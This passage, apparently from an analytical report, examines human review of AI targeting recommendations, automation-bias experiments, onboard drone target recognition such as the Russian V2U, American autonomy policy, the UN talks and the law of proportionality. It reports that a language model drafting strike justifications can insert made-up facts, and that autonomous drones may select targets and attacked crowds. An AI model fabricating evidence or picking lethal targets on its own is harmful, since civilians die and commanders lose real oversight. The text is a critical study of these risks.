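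The wording of a label may affect how readily people accept it. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment, paired people with a software agent that labelled targets. The paper reports the most distrust when the agent said what it "thinks" the label should be, and suggests that people more readily accept a target the agent has "marked". The agent also had different amounts of autonomy in the two versions, so the wording may not be the cause.

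### Rankings and draft legal justifications

Claude, a language model that reportedly ranks targets and drafts legal justifications in Maven, may have produced some of what the approver reads. Military Times describes the ranking as semi-autonomous, and Khlaaf said in August that the Pentagon had confirmed using Claude through Maven for targeting. Neither account includes an error rate for the rankings or a sample of the drafts.

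If staff have time to examine only 50 of 400 ranked targets, they will probably start at the top, and they will presume the first few are important. That presumption could make more civilian harm seem proportionate. A high rank may be based on a ten-year-old record, and staff can't tell this from the target's position on the list.

Missing evidence can be harder to notice when a language model drafts the justification for a strike. A lawyer who writes one from scratch has to find a fact to support each point, so he or she tends to notice when evidence is missing. A language model can fill the gap with made-up facts, and the lawyer who edits the draft then has to notice that something is missing from a text that reads as complete. Even a flawless draft will also repeat errors in the target file, so if the file describes a load of pipes as a launcher, the draft will justify attacking the pipes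 on that basis.

Drafting software could still be useful if it linked every factual statement to a dated source and left a visible blank where it had none. Staff could also use it to draft the case against a strike. But that draft would rely on the same file as the case for the strike, so it would be more likely to reveal weak reasoning than false information in the file.

Khlaaf cited a translation error described in an Associated Press investigation into Israeli use of such models. Software translating intercepted Arabic confused something like "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the mistake, but a reviewer who read only the translation would have had little reason to question it, because "payload" makes sense in a conversation between suspected militants.

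### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known figure for review time comes from a single Israeli intelligence officer who spoke to +972 Magazine about Lavender, the software that rated Gaza's residents for their resemblance to known militants. In the passage that appears in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), the officer said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that about 20 seconds per target was normal. A post from Utrecht University quotes the officer as saying, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target". Elliott's summary describes this as the time that "the analyst" spends, which makes it sound like an average for the whole system.

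The officer used those seconds to check that the person was male. According to the magazine, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. Other staff may have spent much longer finding the person, estimating the number of bystanders and choosing a bomb. Elliott therefore asks whether a second group of analysts vetted the targets before the strike team received them. The military says that analysts verified each target independently, but it has not published records of review times that would show whether this is true.

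Even with so many names, commanders could have allowed longer reviews by assigning more people or attacking more slowly. Reviewing Lavender's peak list of 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in about 46 days.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The American figure is a goal, and descriptions of it vary. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour, including decisions to choose and to dismiss targets. C4ISRNET quotes another line from the same report, about helping "a commander" to process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The Army Times headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, refers to targets instead of decisions, but none of these versions mentions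 1,000 strikes.

One person making a thousand decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. The exercises used a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, who would have 72 seconds per decision if they divided the cases among themselves. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to look at every case, each would have 24 seconds. But if analysts could dismiss 900 cases as obvious false alerts, a commander working alone would have 36 seconds for each of the remaining 100.

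The goal is less alarming than it first sounds because it includes dismissals, and wrongly dismissing a target kills nobody directly. But 36 seconds is too short to watch a minute of video or ask another unit what it knows about the house. The pace was far slower even on the first day of the war with Iran, when American forces had prepared many of the targets in advance.

Long lists of targets add to the pressure on reviewers. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot supervising armed drones whose software rapidly lists targets. In a hurry, the pilot might not notice that one target is a civilian aircraft.

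### Experiments on following machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgement in a simulated drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After answering, they received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

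The robot disagreed with the participant at random, half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. It had introduced itself as fallible, and participants never learned which of their answers were correct.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
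| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Because the robot disagreed at random, its disagreements were right only when the participant had been wrong, which was about 28% of the time in the first experiment. Participants who ignored it would have stayed about 72% accurate. They had no way of knowing this, and in the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Making the robot look less human hardly helped, since people changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65% with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

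Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military procedure. Participants had to remember a symbol they had glimpsed, whereas an analyst can replay the video. Participants who felt surer of their first answer were more likely to keep it, so analysts might defer to the machine less often, though combat stress could make them defer more. The results are good evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine they know little about, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to trained analysts.

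A larger experiment found a similar tendency in a simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer each one. In most of the ten rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then offered advice, and the person could switch answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

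People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice agrees with the person about half the time, so they may have switched in up to 46% of the rounds where they disagreed with it. With AI advice, the estimated switching rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

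Switching can be reasonable, though. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and so had good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that training might help staff to tell good advice from bad, although the experiment didn't train anyone.

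Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Their argument is more convincing for new recruits than for experienced analysts, though experience does not rule out mistakes. They cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The automated tracking and identification systems had failed, and units habitually left the automatic settings on.

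*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied participants closer to military users. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a written dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. When the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer (49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

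No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because someone asked again. The cadets were about 19 on average, and the dilemma involved millions of deaths. Still, the near-identical rates suggest that replacing a machine's recommendation with a colleague's would not by itself make an approver more independent.

### How many deaths experts accept, and the pull of a number

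Officers with long service took part in an earlier experiment, without AI, on how many civilian deaths an attack may cause. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, questioned 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academics who study the law or ethics of war, and 960 members of the American public. Participants read about attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a small air base, with no less harmful way to achieve the aim. They could forbid any civilian deaths, allow almost any number or set a limit. These are the limits they set:

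| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of the officers who named a limit for the headquarters would accept no more than 30 deaths, and another quarter would accept 200 or more. Some officers would therefore approve an attack forecast to kill 100 people and others would refuse it, even if they all trusted the forecast completely. American officers set higher limits than Israeli ones and disagreed more among themselves. Combat experience made no clear difference.

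The officers and academics understood the rule. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers and on average allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. But *Unreliable protection* (2020), the journal version of the study, concludes that neither group came close enough to agreement. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responded to the study, attributes part of the spread in answers to different guesses about how much each attack would achieve. A commander with a full briefing might have to guess less.

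To test for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, some participants were first told that the attack would kill 30 civilians. The number affected the answers of the academics and the public, but Statman and colleagues found no such effect among officers. This is encouraging, though the officers were divided among six versions of the questionnaire, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

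In a strike review, anchoring could distort the civilian count. Suppose the software displays an estimate of two people in a house, but an analyst would have estimated ten from the video alone. If the analyst gives both figures equal weight, the new estimate is six. That would be sensible if the software had good separate evidence for its estimate, but not if it were only a district average. A cut-off can also act as an anchor, because a forecast of four deaths looks small beside a limit of five.

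### Errors that a reviewer can't see

More time helps a reviewer catch a mistake only if the evidence they see contains a sign of it. A reviewer who looks closely at a picture may see that a supposed launcher is a load of pipes. But if the software and the reviewer both rely on a database that lists a school as a barracks, as in Minab, the entry will match the recommendation however long the reviewer studies it.

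Suppose software makes 100 wrong recommendations, 40 because it misread a picture and 60 because the records it used were false. A reviewer who sees only the same pictures and records might catch 32 of the misread pictures (80%) and none of the false records. With unlimited time, the reviewer could catch at most all 40 misread pictures. Checking a separate source that exposed half of the false records would catch another 30 errors.

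A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They had seen the software work in other conditions and had time to report the problem, unlike an approver who sees one result for a few seconds.

### What software can catch

The best reply to these criticisms is that people also make many mistakes, as the strike team in Kabul did. According to Probasco, staff without Maven collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand, with many chances for error. Software can monitor the edge of the picture without fatigue while the crew concentrates on the truck.

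Suppose a tired operator notices 70 of every 100 civilians who walk into view, and software detects 60. If their misses are independent, only 12 civilians are missed by both (0.3 × 0.4 × 100), compared with 30 by the operator alone. Adding the software therefore helps even though it detects fewer civilians than the operator does. If darkness hides the same people from both, the gain is much smaller.

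Automation bias also does less damage when software is used to warn about civilians. An operator who too readily believes a false alert delays or cancels a strike, which may let a real attacker escape, whereas one who too readily believes a "hostile" label may kill an innocent person. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that people were civilians than one that they were enemies, so the robot had less influence when following it could lead to a wrongful killing. Warning software is still dangerous if staff come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that an area is clear of civilians.

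### Designing a better review

One common proposal is to have people make a judgement before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate first, or showing advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. But participants in their own experiments, and in Horowitz and Kahn's, gave an answer before they saw the advice, and many still abandoned it. The first judgement would be more useful if the system saved it and sent every disagreement to a second reviewer who didn't know which answer came from the software.

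Showing a range keeps an estimate from looking more precise than it is. A commander learns much more from "at least 4, possibly 10" than from "4". But the range has to be based on how far off past counts were. If staff have never compared their counts with the number of people actually inside a target, "4 to 10" is still a guess, and it may anchor the commander as firmly as a single number.

A force could test whether reviewers are really checking by inserting cases it knows to be false. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer approves 12 of 20 false targets, the force learns that the reviewer missed most of the planted errors, which approval records wouldn't show. Supervisors would have to run these cases on a system that can't send orders to a weapon. The method tests only the kinds of error that someone has thought to include. A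 few male civilians would have been enough to test the reported Lavender check, because a reviewer who confirms only that a target is male would approve them all.

Better explanations may also help. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on people working with AI, recommends making a system's reasoning and corrections visible while avoiding social cues that inflate expectations. For a strike, a list of dated sources would be more useful than a fluent paragraph because the reviewer could check each source. Kremnitzer instead proposes that approvers ask how many of their own side's civilians they would accept as casualties if the enemy attacked a target of similar value. This could counter a tendency to overrate the target, though people would still disagree about the answer.

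Only a requirement for separate evidence deals directly with false records. The system could block approval until a reviewer enters information that the software did not use, such as what a new drone pass showed or what someone who knows the street said in a call. Reviewers in a hurry might paste in a report the software had already used, so a second person would need to check where the information came from.

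Checking cases against a separate source takes staff. If finding and reading that source takes ten minutes, one reviewer can handle six cases an hour, so checking 1,000 an hour would take 167 reviewers. The Pentagon has been cutting some of the people best placed to do this work. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced the civilian casualty assessment team at the Middle East command from ten people to one.

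## Drones that recognise targets on board

An operator can call off a strike only while the drone can receive commands. In Ukraine, Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio links, often just before a drone reaches its target. Both sides have put recognition software on the drone itself so that it can finish an attack after the link fails.

Drones can use onboard target recognition in two ways. In lock-on guidance, an operator selects a vehicle on the video and the drone follows it to impact. In area search, someone sends the drone to an area and it attacks whatever matches a type of target, which may be something no person has looked at.

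### Lock-on guidance

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a small computer called TFL-1 for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera. After the pilot selects a target, the computer takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. That distance takes about 18 seconds at an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour. RBC-Ukraine puts the computer's price at $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the cost of a typical FPV drone. According to Trench Art, large-scale use of such guidance began in 2025 on small FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

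The companies say the module produces two to four times as many successful hits, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. A hit presumably means reaching the object the pilot chose. If 20 of every 100 drones hit without the module, 40 to 80 would hit with it. This could protect bystanders, because fewer jammed drones would come down somewhere else. But if the pilot has mistaken a farmer's truck for a military one, better guidance makes the drone more likely to kill the farmer.

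Russia uses lock-on guidance in the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, explains that the drone's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, and continues the attack if the link to the pilot fails. Because the software does not classify the object as a tank or a bus, it can't detect that the pilot chose the wrong target or that it has switched to following a passing lorry. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

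It is hard to tell from video whether a person or software steered a drone at the end of its flight. An operator of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone, described an AI feature that "takes over" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one Lancet strike told Bondar's institute, CSIS, that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

### Who commands Ukrainian strikes

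Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that an operator makes the final strike decision, and other reporting mostly supports this. DroneXL (2026) describes The Fourth Law's current guidance as "level 1", in which a person picks every target. It also reports that Ukraine has people select targets for long-range missions because the drones spend hours over civilian areas.

This rule may not be permanent, because at least one maker wants to build drones that can choose their own targets. The Fourth Law has a five-stage plan for full autonomy, according to UNITED24 Media, and its stated goal is fully autonomous strike drones, according to RBC-Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that Ukrainian systems "typically" do not find, select and engage targets on their own, so there may be exceptions, but none of this shows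 that a Ukrainian drone has chosen its own target.

Even when true, the makers' claim covers only the choice of target. If a child runs up to the truck after the link has failed, the pilot who chose the truck can no longer call off the attack.

### V2U

The best-documented candidate for area search is the V2U, a Russian drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region.

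V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, so an operator could have been connected. Bondar reports that examples from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. This is strong evidence that nobody could steer those drones after launch, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a crew could have loaded coordinates or a picture beforehand. The case for independent selection also relies on the drone's powerful onboard computer, its reported use of a public object detector called YOLOv5, and Ukrainian observations of how it behaves.

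Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote later in 2026, says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia has come closest. It also says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The confusion seems to come from differing definitions of autonomy. The paper's strictest definition includes planning a route and choosing how to strike, while the usual American definition requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets by itself. The V2U, as Bondar describes it, meets the American definition.

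There is no public accuracy figure for the V2U. Cranny-Evans (2025) notes that it is unclear what the drone has been trained to attack. Bondar writes that the V2U can recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. If "human activity" is enough to trigger an attack, the software may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians.

Ukrainian media reported in September 2025 that V2U drones had attacked groups of people, including at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects these reports, but its summaries are AI-generated and do not establish why the market was hit. The software could have chosen the crowd, or a person could have aimed the drone at the market. The reports predate the recovered examples without modems, which makes it harder to rule out an operator.

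### Limits instead of an estimate

A collateral-damage estimate requires a location, but when a drone is launched to search an area, nobody knows where its target will be. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. So nobody can estimate casualties for that target before launch, and if the drone has no communications link, nobody can do so after launch either.

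In principle, the drone could count the people around a target before it attacks. But it would detect only those outdoors, and someone would have to decide in advance how many people nearby should rule out an attack.

What a commander can do is set limits. Suppose the commander in the invented rocket case sends an area-search drone into the valley with these instructions:

| Limit | Setting | What it assumes about civilians |
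|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 5 km of a set point | Few civilians are inside, or they are far from anything the drone might attack |
| Time | 30 minutes | Civilians will not move into the area before the search ends |
| Target type | Rocket launchers only | Civilians do not use or stand beside objects that look like launchers |
| Confidence | A score of at least 0.9 | The software rarely gives civilian vehicles such a high score in this landscape |

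The area limit matters because the software could mistake any civilian vehicle in the area for a target. Suppose the launchers have already left, 200 civilian vehicles remain, and the software has a 1% chance of wrongly matching each one. If the errors are independent and the drone examines every vehicle, the chance that it attacks one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Shrinking the area to one containing 20 vehicles cuts that to 18%. Reducing the false-match rate to 0.1% while keeping all 200 vehicles has the same effect.

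A short limit on search time helps only if someone checked the area recently. If the last surveillance was a week earlier, even a 30-minute search relies on outdated information about where civilians are.

The risk to civilians also depends heavily on the target type. Few civilian vehicles resemble a rocket launcher, but a drone set to attack "vehicles" could hit almost anyone on the road. Even a narrow category can include wrecks, which villagers may be stripping for parts.

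The confidence limit is only as reliable as the software's calibration in that landscape and season. A high limit may also make the drone miss so many camouflaged targets that its users lower the limit.

None of these limits depends on how many people are near a real launcher. The software could correctly give a launcher outside a school a score of 0.95 whether the playground was empty or full.

A force could still calculate an average for the whole mission, but it could be far too low for a particular attack because launcher crews don't choose their positions at random. If 50 people are outdoors in each square kilometre and the weapon endangers everyone within 50 metres, an attack at a random point would endanger an average of 50 × π × 0.05², or about 0.4 people. If the crew hides in a village, ten people could be within 50 metres. Using the average for a district of Gaza to estimate how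 many people are in one house has the same problem.

### After the last human look

Lock-on guidance allows an estimate for the chosen target, but the estimate becomes less reliable once nobody can see the scene. Suppose passers-by arrive at random at an average of six an hour, and five minutes pass between the last human look and impact. The expected number of arrivals is 6 × 5/60, or 0.5. The chance that nobody arrives is e^(−0.5), about 61%, so the chance that at least one person has arrived is:

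1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

With the same rate of arrivals, the chance changes quickly with the delay.

| Time since the last human look | Expected arrivals | Chance that someone has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 0.03 | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 39% |
| 40 minutes | 4 | 98% |

A drone with TFL-1 makes its final run in roughly 18 seconds, while a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would take 40 minutes to cover 40 kilometres. A short delay is much less reassuring in a busy place. If 600 people arrive at a market entrance each hour, three would be expected to arrive in 18 seconds, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will.

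Someone who arrives may also leave before impact. If each passer-by takes one minute to cross the danger area, only those who arrive in the final minute are still there at impact, and the chance that anyone is present falls from 39% to about 10%. If people stop to talk or shop, the chance stays close to 39%. The calculation also assumes that people arrive independently, so it would be unreliable for a school gate at the end of the day, when many people arrive together.

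These are the chances that someone is present, not that someone dies. But an analyst using the American estimating method would leave out unknown passers-by, and without a link to the drone, nobody can make up for that by delaying the strike until they leave.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or specify what level of judgment is appropriate.

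The directive treats lock-on guidance as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the target. The operator may also select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a model of tank is not enough, so a drone that searches for any tank of that model counts as autonomous. The definition depends on how a force intends to use a weapon as well as on what its software can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

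An area-search attack drone would normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

Before development, the officials must verify that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The directive sets no maximum for expected civilian casualties and does not require an estimate for each target. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or, if it has a link to an operator, ask for further input.

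On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public text in early December.

Other American documents point towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes its statement that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which does not contradict the doctrine because the doctrine concerns the future.

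Congress may write some of the directive's rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement. It would also require a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a database of failures and near misses. The targeting records could help investigators work out why a drone attacked a market. A one-way attack drone usually destroys its own computer, so it would probably have to transmit the records before impact. In the summer it was unclear whether the bill would pass, and the House version was less specific.

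### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but countries disagree about whether to add rules specific to them.

A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. In March 2026, according to ThePrint, the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Like the American directive, it did not specify how much control is enough. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. Its members agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should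 be legally binding.

That decision passed to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

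The conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

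The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Such a ban would cover a V2U that selected people as targets but might not cover one that attacked only tanks, so limits on where and when it could search would still matter. The ICRC also cited a resolution, approved by a UN General Assembly committee in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

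## What the law asks of a numerical estimate

The law of war applies to every drone strike. Its main rules on attacks are in Articles 51 and 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Neither article sets a permissible number of deaths or prescribes a way of estimating them. A casualty estimate can help a commander apply the rules, but a strike can be unlawful even when the estimate is zero.

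### The duties in Articles 51 and 57

IIHL (2021), a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Italy, divides Article 57 into seven duties. Attackers must:

1. take constant care, throughout military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects
2. do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful
3. take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm
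4. refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate
5. cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive
6. give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it
7. choose the least dangerous target for civilians when several offer a similar military advantage

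Article 51 restates the fourth duty, known as proportionality, as a ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

An attacker must first take precautions to reduce civilian harm, and proportionality then applies to the harm that precautions can't remove. In the invented truck strike, the large bomb would kill an expected 2.4 civilians and the small missile 0.6. If both weapons were available and either would destroy the launcher at the same risk to the attacker's own forces, choosing the bomb would break the third duty, even if 2.4 expected deaths would not be excessive for a launcher that is firing on a town.

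What the precautions rules require depends heavily on what is "feasible". A group of writers with military experience explain in Just Security that a force may need its surveillance drone more urgently elsewhere, and that a warning may let the target escape. Where drones are available, one could watch for civilians before the attack, and a second could look for passers-by while the first guides the weapon. The writers think the precautions rules protect civilians more than proportionality does, because proportionality compares two unlike things that are both hard to measure. They also caution that many of these procedures come from counter-insurgency campaigns and would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength.

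The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though both accept duties to take precautions and avoid excessive harm. According to Just Security's article on statistical estimates in Gaza, their definitions omit the word "all" before "feasible precautions" and do not mention constant care. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards both elements as customary law, which binds countries that have not joined the protocol.

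The fourth duty covers deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or any combination of them. The American worksheet estimates only the number of casualties. At Hawija, where a strike by crewed aircraft damaged about 6,000 homes, even an exact casualty estimate would have left out much of the harm.

The protocol's word "expected" is also easy to confuse with the mathematical term. Suppose a house has a 20% chance of holding ten civilians, all of whom would die, and an 80% chance of being empty. The mathematical expectation is two deaths, the most likely outcome is none, and the worst is ten. The protocol does not specify the average as the relevant figure. A commander who sees only the average cannot consider the 20% chance of killing ten civilians.

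### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, using the information available at the time. A strike can therefore be lawful even if it kills far more people than forecast, or unlawful even if it kills nobody. The standard also covers information the commander lacked but should have had. A Just Security article by military authors describes the test as what the attacker "knew, or should have known".

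An American air strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017, probably by a crewed aircraft, shows why the second half of that phrase matters. According to Defense Daily, the bomb killed two snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that Richardson would have refused to approve it if he had known so many were there.

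Defense Daily says the protocol would not make this attack illegal. That may be right, but Richardson's ignorance does not settle the question. Bad weather had prevented continuous video of the building for two days, and the information available before the strike was conflicting about whether the risk to civilians was high. Whether he should have known more depends on what other sources he could have consulted and whether the troops facing the snipers could have waited.

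### The cut-off value

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is a preset number of expected civilian casualties. If an estimate exceeds it, the commander must pass the decision to someone more senior. Under the 2009 version of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's estimating instruction, that meant the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the power.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the idea to a drone mission on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar, but a military lawyer in Florida blocked the strike because four people were standing around Omar and nobody could prove they were not civilians. Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the crew lost him.

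Some months later, the American command for the Middle East held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten explained that with a limit of six, a commander who saw four people could go ahead. He blames drone video for the change, because it let lawyers and others far from the battlefield watch the target and join the argument. But a limit of six would have let the strike proceed without establishing whether the four were bodyguards.

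American forces were already using a cut-off of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had defined the formal term by 13 February 2009, when their instruction called it the "primary decision aid" for casualty estimates. Some later accounts say the United States began using the cut-off in 2011, which is too late. Defense Daily writes that numerical limits evolved into the formal term by that year.

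The American figures in the table come from Gersten and Defense Daily. The Israeli ones come from intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, and from a New York Times investigation described in Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. They apply to air strikes in general, including many by crewed aircraft.

| Campaign and target | Reported limit or allowance |
|---|---|
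| United States, invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| United States, Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| United States, most targets for much of the Obama administration | 0 |
| Israel, junior fighters marked by Lavender, first weeks of the Gaza war | 15 or 20 |
| Israel, wide range of targets approved by mid-ranking officers, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 |
| Israel, battalion or brigade commanders, on several occasions | More than 100 |

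The two Israeli reports support each other but describe different rules. One ties the number to the target's rank, and the other ties it to the approving officer's rank. The officers told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the army had allowed no civilian deaths when killing low-ranking militants. According to Country News, the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods followed the law.

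Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, concluded from a strike on Jabaliya that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian casualties as the United States had in its war against Islamic State. The table is consistent with that conclusion, but an American cut-off of zero did not ban strikes expected to kill civilians, because officers could ask for a higher limit. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of the Middle East command, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". A fair comparison of two forces would require knowing both where each set its limit and how often senior officers refused requests to raise it.

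Forces could also breach a cut-off without asking for approval. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, Iraq, that killed civilians. A military report found that the strike had violated the cut-off, written in the report as "NCV = 0".

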